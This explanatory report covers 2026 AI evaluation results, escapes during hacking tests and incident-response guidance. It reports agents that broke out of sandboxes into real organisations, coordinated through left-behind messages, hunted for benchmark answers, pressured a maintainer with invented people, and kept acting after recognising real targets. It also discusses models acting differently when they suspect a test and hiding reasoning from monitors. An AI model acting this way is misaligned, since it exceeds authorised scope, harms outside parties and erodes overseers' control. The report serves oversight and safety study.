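On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished one attempt in ten. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps and finished six or seven attempts in ten. The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public benchmark with 41 tasks that measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in a browser component. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level, while the leading models reached it on 20 tasks on average. This is stronger evidence of a gap than the number of finished attempts on "The Last Ones", because a model that succeeded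 half the time would almost never fail all 41 tasks.

A weakness of the institutes' estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is that it depends entirely on ExploitBench. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a score of 100% on the same benchmark and warned that exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given but used a different one it remembered.

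TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the institutes tested the American models with their safeguards disabled, which is the right way to compare what the models can do. But the public versions of the American models have their safeguards on, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. An ordinary user might therefore get more help with an attack from Kimi K3, even though it is the less capable model.

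### GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI's published tests of GPT-6 Astra focused more on how the model behaves than on what it can do. In simulated hacking exercises, other AI models generated the responses to Astra's actions, so it couldn't reach any real system. When AISI didn't specify whether internet access was allowed, Astra took harmful actions against simulated outsiders in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI explicitly prohibited internet access, this fell to 2 of 500. With this many runs, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

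Astra asked the user for permission 81% of the time. In 27% of cases, however, it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of these its reasoning showed that it knew the messages were automated. It also frequently considered that the environment might be a simulation. If it misbehaves only when it correctly believes this, the result would be much weaker evidence about real use. AISI was still investigating. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that agents in AISI's own tests had already acted against real outsiders, which gave it reason to investigate.

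OpenAI's own tests were more reassuring. The company placed a forbidden target within reach of models working on very hard hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit it in 59.6% of cases, and Astra never did. On 28 September, however, AISI announced that in a new simulation Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results may be correct, because a model can learn to stay within its limits in one kind of situation and still exceed them in another. But the AISI result seems to weaken OpenAI's general claim that Astra is better at staying within its authorized scope.

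AISI also studied whether people could supervise Astra by reading its reasoning. On mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing any reasoning, Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 3.6 minutes, though AISI thinks familiar questions may have inflated Astra's figure. Astra followed instructions about what its written reasoning should look like in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for its predecessor. A model with these abilities could do more without writing out its reasoning, or could alter the reasoning it writes.

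The government result mainly confirms OpenAI's own tests, which had reached a similar conclusion. AISI also found a practical problem that affects outside testers. On long simulated attacks, OpenAI's interface did not return up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning. AISI had too little time to finish testing Astra as an agent, and it did not test whether the model could evade a monitor.

### Effects on releases and safeguards

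| Model | First available | Results published | What the government testers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | September 2025 | Two security flaws that OpenAI had missed |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | Private tests, and benchmarks the developer hadn't chosen |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected partners | 13 April 2026 | A long simulated attack, with rival companies' models on the same test |
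| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | A comparison with unfiltered American models |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 (summary), 28 September (new simulation) | Behaviour under unclear instructions, and the missing summaries |

None of these results became public before at least some users had access to the model. The Kimi K3 assessment came closest, appearing four days before 27 July, the date by which Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights. Nothing in the public record suggests that Moonshot AI reconsidered publishing them.

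There is also no documented case of a government result changing whether or when a company released a model. Anthropic had already limited Mythos Preview to selected partners when it announced the model on 7 April, six days before AISI published its results. AISI may have shared them privately with Anthropic before then, but neither has said they influenced the decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* attributes Astra's rating, the company's highest for hacking risk, to OpenAI's own investigation. The outside tests of Astra's hacking ability that OpenAI used came from Irregular, a private company.

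Officials have claimed wider effects. The British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the Mythos test had made other countries "extremely interested" in working with AISI, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Lutnick said the DeepSeek evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Kendall's claim is plausible, but neither she nor Lutnick cited a decision that a test had changed.

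The best-documented effects are the repairs to safeguards, perhaps partly because a flaw is easier to act on than a score. An engineer who learns of a gap in a filter can close it and check that the same attack no longer works. But a company that learns its model finished 3 of 10 simulated attacks still has to decide how many would be too many, and AISI's published results don't set a limit.

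## How are evaluations themselves kept safe?

UK AISI runs its attack tests on simulated networks, but in July 2026 some of the agents it was testing acted against real people and organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents the same month.

Some tests only require a model to write text, such as answers to virology questions, but a hacking test gives an agent a computer, tools and hours to work with nobody approving each step. Evaluators have often switched off some of the agent's safeguards as well, to find out the most it can do. Good elicitation therefore makes a test more dangerous as well as more accurate. Evaluators rely on a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, to keep the agent away from real systems. Weak containment mattered less when models could do little harm outside the sandbox.

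### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents working on ExploitGym, a very hard hacking benchmark, got past the controls that separated them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they exchanged messages and divided up the work. They obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face.

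OpenAI blames both the models' behaviour and its own precautions. The agents were mainly trying to cheat by finding the benchmark's answers, and they rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved make up 22% of the benchmark's 898 tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed in their messages. Unsolvable tasks distort scores, and here they also seem to have pushed agents towards riskier methods.

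OpenAI ran these evaluations without the filters and monitors that it uses elsewhere. One of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how serious it was. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the May warnings.

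OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The tests used an environment built by the company Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the test machines were connected to the internet even though the models were told in the prompt that they were not.

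Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same organisation, where the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the sixth, an internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". That explains how the models came to attack real systems, but it less convincingly explains why Opus 4.7 continued, since in all four runs the model eventually identified the target as real in its written reasoning.

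UK AISI's case differs from both because the agents' internet access was intentional. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm and stopped the tests within about an hour of noticing unusual traffic on 28 July.

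Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs, or 21% of the 43 it made, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, or 3% of its 35. The usual error bars don't apply to these rates because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

AISI names several causes. The agents were persistent, the task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI also had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran, and it hadn't told the agents what they must not do online. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits it was too slow to reconsider.

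Between July and October, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. About half of the accounts involved actions that reached an outside party. In one, a Gemini model breached three companies in May, and Google took about four months to confirm it.

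AISI has no model to sell, and its report describes AISI's own mistakes. Both facts count against the suspicion, which the law firm Pinsent Masons attributes to some commentators, of a stunt to show off the developers' products.

### NIST's workshop and the ten practices

NIST had begun working on AI incidents before any of this became public. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan asked it to help add AI to existing standards for incident response. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Response*, reminded participants of this request at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, in which more than 400 people took part. According to OpenAI's later reconstruction, one of its agents in training had left the first message for other agents two days before the workshop.

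NIST's report on the workshop explains why ordinary methods may fail. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, conventional monitoring can miss changes in a model's behaviour. Isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can use several services, and investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because a model's output varies. According to the news site MeriTalk, participants also warned that agents may act faster than people can respond, and that the records investigators need may contain private information.

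On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test sandboxes.

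| Phase | Practices | Example of a step |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Block every network destination that is not on an approved list |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Place bait that only an agent outside its limits would find |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Save the logs and pause similar agents |
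| Recover | 7. Stronger containment before restarting | Replay the incident to check that the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Tell every organisation whose systems the agent compromised |

The agencies say a "control incident" occurs when agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits on the task, or its means of human oversight. A "near-miss" falls short of a control incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an agent in Anthropic's tests had found the open connection and ignored it, that would probably have been a near-miss.

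Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates from an AI system. Developers had asked for a definition like this. Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST in March 2026 that existing definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). The new definition also covers events that involve no hacking, such as an agent making an unauthorised payment.

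"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. National Law Review explains that this excludes an agent that obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page. The word is harder to apply when agents influence each other. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, then ran it after another agent instructed it to.

Practice 7 includes a precaution specific to AI. If an incident happens during training, the developer should recover without reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect next time. METR fears that the developer might otherwise train a model to hide its misbehaviour.

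Some organisations that will use the guidance gave input on it through the NIST AI Consortium's Task Group 8, which MeriTalk describes as a forum for developers and evaluators of highly capable agents.

### Applying the practices to Anthropic's incidents

Practice 1, which addresses the open internet connection most directly, calls for operators to limit an agent's network access to a strict list of approved destinations and route its traffic through a monitored gateway. With such a list, a misunderstanding about internet access would have left the models with too little access instead of too much. The agencies also recommend testing the controls before use, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. One attempt to load an outside web page from a test machine could have exposed the mistake.

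Practice 3, on monitoring, might not have prevented the first breach, but it could have shortened the delay between the earliest incidents in April and Anthropic's discovery of them on 24 July. Practice 8 matters because the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July learned of the breaches only when Anthropic told them.

None of the ten practices specifically covers how a developer and an outside evaluator divide responsibility, which is where the misunderstanding arose. The approved list can also fail if each company thinks the other maintains it. The workshop report comes closer to addressing this problem because participants asked for stronger contracts and clear responsibilities across vendors.

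The practices fit this case well, but the agencies published them 11 weeks after Anthropic's account. An incident the practices prevented, or at least a near miss they caught, would be better evidence.

### Outside victims and voluntary reporting

The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar praises the agencies for making a start but objects that the guidance is written for the wrong readers. None of the outside organisations affected by agents was training or testing one at the time. The agencies advise operators to monitor the model, the harness, the computer and the network, but the writer also wants monitoring of the accounts and access tokens that agents use. A victim would have its own records of these, which an agent couldn't alter.

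Late notification makes those records more important. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, according to the same article, and many companies keep logs for only 90 days. Google's four-month delay would exceed that limit, so the evidence could be gone before a victim knows to look for it. Mitiga could benefit if companies bought more security services, but readers can check its argument about dates for themselves.

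The agencies do not appear to have replied directly. In their defence, better containment protects outsiders who never read the guidance, and under Practice 8 operators should notify those outsiders. NIST also plans to extend its main incident response guide, possibly with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, but it has set no deadline. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA issued separate advice on 3 December 2026 for organisations defending against AI-driven attacks.

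Voluntary reporting is a further weakness. Under Practice 9, organisations should meet any legal duty to report, and may then choose to share details of control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA. Cybersecurity law may require a report when an agent breaks into a company, but may not when an agent only sends unauthorised messages. Slides from the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish formal reports to an authority from the continuous exchange of lessons among developers, researchers and others, and much of what Practice 9 adds is this kind of exchange.

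Nobody can calculate how often such incidents happen without complete reporting. The Mitiga co-founder has counted more than 80, while companies have disclosed about 30. Calculating a rate also requires the total number of runs. Anthropic's figure of six in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those runs actually had the connection open.

A National Law Review article predicts that the practices will gain force anyway, because courts, insurers and business partners may use them to judge whether a company acted reasonably. The article's main author belongs to a task force of NIST's consortium. Her prediction is plausible, since a company that ignored published federal advice would struggle to defend its conduct after a breach.

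### The cost to measurement

Some precautions improve a test as well as making it safer. AISI will check that each task can be solved in the intended way, which removes one pressure on agents to break the rules and prevents misleadingly low scores. Stopping agents from communicating protects outsiders and keeps the runs independent.

Cutting off internet access has greater drawbacks. AISI had allowed access because a human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools. Without those tools, the tests would elicit less of what the agents can do. AISI is now building finer network controls, and its staff will have to justify internet access each time. An approved list could let an agent download standard tools, but the evaluator would have to guess in advance which ones a capable agent would need.

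Evaluators can also simulate the internet, as AISI did for GPT-6 Astra, but a model that suspects a simulation may behave differently. A more convincing simulation would reduce that problem but could make a containment failure worse. Anthropic points out that hacking tests often include realistic details, so a model that reaches a real company has little reason to think it has left the exercise.

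Restoring safeguards changes what the test measures. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions could reduce models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. But testing what someone who stole the model could do with it still requires the safeguards to be off, so the evaluator must then rely on containment and monitoring.

A monitor that stops a run also leaves that run's outcome unknown. Suppose it stops 10 runs out of 100 and 50 of the others succeed. Without the interruptions, the model would have succeeded in 50 to 60 runs. Evaluators can report that range, but it will be widest for the models that most often exceed their limits.

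The easiest precaution is to tell the agent what is off limits, which almost eliminated harmful actions in AISI's simulated tests of Astra. But people who use agents at work will often forget to set such limits. To learn how a model behaves without those limits, evaluators have to leave the instructions unclear, so those tests need the strongest containment.

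## Why do companies' results differ from outsiders' results?

When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it claimed a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, had measured scores of both 99.9% and 62.7%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two scores came from the same model in two different harnesses.

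### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In ARC Prize's Standard harness, every model plays through the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter harness instead uses the memory features a developer built for its own models. With Astra, it keeps the private reasoning between moves and condenses the history of a long game into a summary.

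Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on how many moves a model needs compared with people, as well as on whether it finishes. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
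| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard one.

The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing Astra with other models that used the Standard harness. The 99.9% figure is more useful to a customer who will run Astra through OpenAI's interface, where the same memory features are available, and it would also be better for a danger assessment.

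OpenAI argues that the Standard harness handicaps models trained to remember their reasoning. Turning on the two memory settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize believes that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games while deciding for itself what to write down. OpenAI has a point, but it is a reason to report both scores for every model, which OpenAI didn't do at launch.

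The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Astra at 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, with a footnote disclosing Astra's harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Sol's score came from a different harness, called Standard, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage repeated the comparison without saying so. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra leads by 55 points. Switching Astra to the harness used for its published score adds another 37 points, so about 40% of the gap in the table comes from the harness.

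The table also lists a score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. According to TNW, Nvidia has since built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level. The table therefore can't show how far Astra is ahead of Opus 5 when both have good tools.

### Budget, version and safeguards

Developers also choose how much computing a model may use. OpenAI reports each model's highest score across all effort levels. A draft of the Astra announcement gave 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The final version gave the slightly better result at high effort. The difference is small here, but on a noisier test, choosing the highest score could inflate the result.

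GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking test made from recent vulnerabilities rose from 5.5% to 11.5% after publication because OpenAI had used a level of reasoning that it doesn't sell. An outsider with an ordinary account couldn't reproduce the higher figure.

The model a company tests may differ from the one it releases. In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing results for Llama 4 that came from an internal version. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged the results.

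Safeguards can change both a model's score and how it compares with other models. OpenAI has an internal test of computer tasks chosen to provoke unsafe behaviour. With extra protections off, Astra's failure rate was 2.4%, and that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 22.0%. When OpenAI added an automatic reviewer, the rates were 1.8% and 4.3%. Sol therefore failed about nine times as often as Astra without the reviewer, but only a little more than twice as often with it. On hacking tests, an outsider using the public version of Astra would get much lower scores than OpenAI did, because OpenAI switched off the safeguards that make the public version refuse to write exploits.

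Chance is enough to explain some differences. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing, Anthropic reported a score of 24.7% for its Claude Fable 5 model, while OpenAI reported 21.4% for the same model. That gap of 3.3 points is smaller than Anthropic's standard errors on the test, which were 3.5 to 4.5 points, according to R&D World. For Opus 5, OpenAI's figure was one point higher than Anthropic's.

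### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, the two companies ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each used the other's public programming interface, with some filters relaxed, and they exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. A version of Claude played out invented situations with four OpenAI models and two Claude models, in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. Another copy of Claude then scored each conversation, normally without being told which model it was judging. OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily with clearly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack. Every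 model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, agreeing with users or praising them too much.

OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were slightly better than o3 at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were easier to talk out of refusals. On factual questions without internet access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, whereas o3 answered more often and made more mistakes. OpenAI also ran 13 scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception, 100 times each, and found almost no difference between the companies' models.

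Neither company's results simply favored its own models. Both companies warned against exact comparisons, and their reasons show how a tester's familiarity with its own models can distort results in either direction. Anthropic's harness, built for Claude, made OpenAI's models look worse. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use mistakes in about 6% of conversations, almost certainly because the format was unfamiliar. Claude models also succeeded more often than OpenAI's in a test of secretly carrying out a harmful task. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that gap to the loss of hidden reasoning between turns, the same problem OpenAI later found in ARC Prize's harness.

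OpenAI's prompts had the opposite bias. Its testers had found many of them by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models and then tried them on Claude, which may have had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for. OpenAI's automatic grader also often counted a tactful refusal as a failure, and did so more often with Claude. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI's researchers concluded that these grading errors explained most of Claude's apparent disadvantage on one test of resistance to manipulation.

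The companies also had unequal access to models' private reasoning. Anthropic couldn't use any test that required reading it, while OpenAI could read Opus 4's. OpenAI found Opus 4's reasoning harder to interpret than o3's because Opus 4 avoided words associated with lying even when it misled the user.

OpenAI found that more standardised test software would make joint exercises easier, and saw a role for CAISI and UK AISI in this work. Anthropic expects joint exercises to remain a small part of its testing because they take so much organising. OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out.

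### System cards as evidence

In a system card or launch announcement, the developer chooses the tests, and readers can easily misunderstand the ones it designed itself. OpenAI's launch table gives Astra a rate of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", while Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 51%. OpenAI's test appears to count false claims a model makes about its own abilities, whereas Artificial Analysis tests knowledge. Astra improved on its predecessor in both tests, but a reader who took 4.2% as the rate at which the model invents facts would be badly misled.

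Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, looked in the system card for an explanation of OpenAI's test. They found "barely any details about the evaluation". The card did not even give the number of test items, which is needed to calculate a margin of error.

Published figures can also change. According to TNW, the magazine Fortune compared archived copies of the Astra announcement and found that five results had changed. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The FrontierMath score of a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Two other changes favoured Anthropic's models. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points between runs, but that doesn't fully explain a drop of almost ten points. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI considers late changes normal and suggests that companies say what changed whenever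 they revise a result.

The most serious gap comes from the results a company leaves out. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one and the company compares them on 20 tests. By luck, the new model will score higher on about ten. If the company publishes only those results, every number will be true, but the new model will appear to be better on every test.

There is no evidence that OpenAI did this with Astra. Its table includes two prominent tests on which Astra trails Claude Fable 5.1, and the company admits that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Unfavorable findings like these are among the most credible parts of such documents because the developer had little to gain from exaggerating them.

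### What a developer can do that outsiders can't

The strongest argument for companies evaluating their own models is that they can test them throughout training, while the models are still easy to change. An outsider who gets the finished model a few weeks before release can find a dangerous ability but can't easily tell when or why it appeared.

Developers also know what to expect from their own models. OpenAI investigated ARC Prize's harness because a score of 7.8% seemed too low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. A tester without that knowledge might have accepted the score.

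Good elicitation is expensive too. The 12 runs in ARC Prize's table tested one model on one benchmark and cost about $360,000, equal to 3.6% of CAISI's annual budget of $10 million. Developers own or rent far more computing power, and they can use versions of a model that the public can't get. For example, Anthropic's auditing agent was a variant of Claude trained to be helpful without the usual refusals.

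Some findings are too dangerous to publish in full. While OpenAI was testing Astra on recent software flaws, the model found and used two previously unknown ones. OpenAI is reporting them to the software's maintainers. An evaluator required to release complete transcripts would give attackers the same information.

Finally, some questions are about the company as much as the model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside the companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

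### Developers as judges of their own results

These advantages affect what a developer can find out. The case against proprietary evaluation is that the developer profits from releasing the model, which may influence what it chooses to look for and report. Developers also usually decide whether their results cross a danger threshold they set themselves.

A company's risk assessment can go wrong without anyone hiding a dangerous result, as Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 shows. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. Its models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

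METR (2026), whose review drew on non-public material, judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It criticised the survey's size and wording, and noted that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion about the risk on the original evidence alone, but accepted it because METR's own tests and three months of public use had since suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields. Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but readers of its February report didn't have good grounds to believe it at the time.

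The problem is getting harder for insiders as well. In August 2026, Anthropic judged that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company was less confident in this judgement than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

Some developers accept that their own tests aren't enough. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require technical testing and auditing of frontier models, as it does for aircraft, and to block or reverse the release of models that fail.

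### An index that outsiders can't repeat

In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research Claude performs. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0, where AI isn't involved, to level 5, where it works without humans. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26% of this work at level 4 in August, up from under 1% in February.

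Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* It used its own models to make the ratings. Outsiders can apply Epoch AI's scale to other work, but they can't repeat this measurement without the records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work.

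A fairly small rating error could inflate the index. If Claude really led only 15% of the work, and the rating model wrongly counted one in eight of the other tasks as led by Claude, the index would be about 26%. The February index is some evidence against an error rate this high, because it was below 1% and the same error rate would have made it at least 12%. However, the error rate could have grown since then if more of the work had moved close to the line between levels 3 and 4.

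Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could have people rate a random sample of the records without seeing Claude's ratings. A sample of 400 tasks would give a margin of error of about four percentage points, small enough to distinguish 26% from 15%.

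### What shared methods can fix

Common rules could remove much of the disagreement over harnesses, budgets, model versions and safeguards. Testers would need to state these settings and report every model's results under the same settings. ARC Prize has begun to do this by listing Standard and Provider Adapter scores separately. Using shared graders and having people check a sample of the answers would also have reduced the marking errors in the 2025 exercise.

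Better methods can only partly solve the problem of selective reporting. Developers could agree to a list of tests before a model is ready and publish every result, but an outsider would need access to the company's test records to confirm that nothing was missing. Outsiders also need the company to give them access before they can test unreleased versions or check ratings of internal work.

Outside testers need to read a model's reasoning for some measurements but not for others. ARC Prize never saw Astra's private reasoning, yet it could measure the model's performance with that reasoning intact because OpenAI's interface stored it and returned it to the model. Other developers could offer the same feature without revealing anything. The feature wouldn't help a tester determine whether a model planned to deceive its user, because that requires reading the reasoning.

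## How independent are the testers, and what can the public see?

A developer can influence outside testers because it controls their access to the model. Government testers also answer to politicians, who may want to announce some results and withhold others. A tester can be independent of developers but not of politicians, or the reverse, so readers need to know who pays it, who grants it access, who chooses the tests, who decides what it may publish and who can dismiss it.

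The table compares two government bodies and three private arrangements on these questions. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory that agreed in November 2026 to work inside OpenAI for six weeks. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. In September 2026, Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator, an outside tester who works within the company.

| | CAISSI | UK AISI | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Faculty at Anthropic |
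|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Congress | British government | METR's donors | Transluce, but OpenAI covers computing | Anthropic |
| Who grants access? | Developers | Developers | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who chooses the tests? | CAISSI, some jointly with developers | UK AISI | METR | Transluce, within an agreed scope | Not settled when Anthropic announced it |
| Who decides what to publish? | CAISSI, but the White House can stop it | UK AISI, on terms that are not public | METR, with limited redactions | Transluce, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models | Anthropic reserves approval for new evaluators |
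| Who can end the work? | The administration, or a developer that withdraws | Ministers, or a developer that withdraws | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic |

The developer grants access in every column. The European Commission, which can demand a model, is the main exception.

### CAISSI's money and leaders

CAISI's budget is only $10 million a year, and its money problems began before the current administration. In April 2024, Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* reported that NIST was short of cash and was asking Congress for $65 million to carry out the main parts of President Biden's executive order on AI. An underfunded tester is easier to influence. If it can't buy enough computing power, for instance, it may have to use the developer's and accept the developer's limits.

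The centre has always been close to politics. FedScoop's *Raimondo announces picks for U.S. AI Safety Institute’s director, CTO* reports that its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came directly from a job as a White House economic adviser. Its leadership has since become much less stable. In April 2026 the White House asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his starting. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason, according to Hindustan Times. The next director resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

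The White House has also moved closer to the centre's daily work. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report by the news site The Information that in about April 2026 the commerce secretary invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage the centre. In October the administration was planning to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts broadly agree, though both rely on unnamed officials.

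A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the move. Supporters think CAISI could gain prominence, and perhaps money, by being closer to the president. Critics fear officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Neither report describes an altered finding, but outsiders could not easily detect one if the centre never published the result.

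### What CAISI stopped publishing

The halt began in June 2026, when the centre was still called CAISI. The week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Hindustan Times reported that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. They also told it to remove the announcement of its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI continued to test models and share its findings within the government.

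The centre stopped publishing regular reports on how particular models performed. The Associated Press goes too far in describing it as having stopped publishing its research. Scale AI released the DualChem benchmark, which it developed with CAISSI, in October, and CAISSI opened its draft guidance on uplift studies for comment in November. CAISI and UK AISI also published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, after the regular reports had stopped, and it seems to have been the last.

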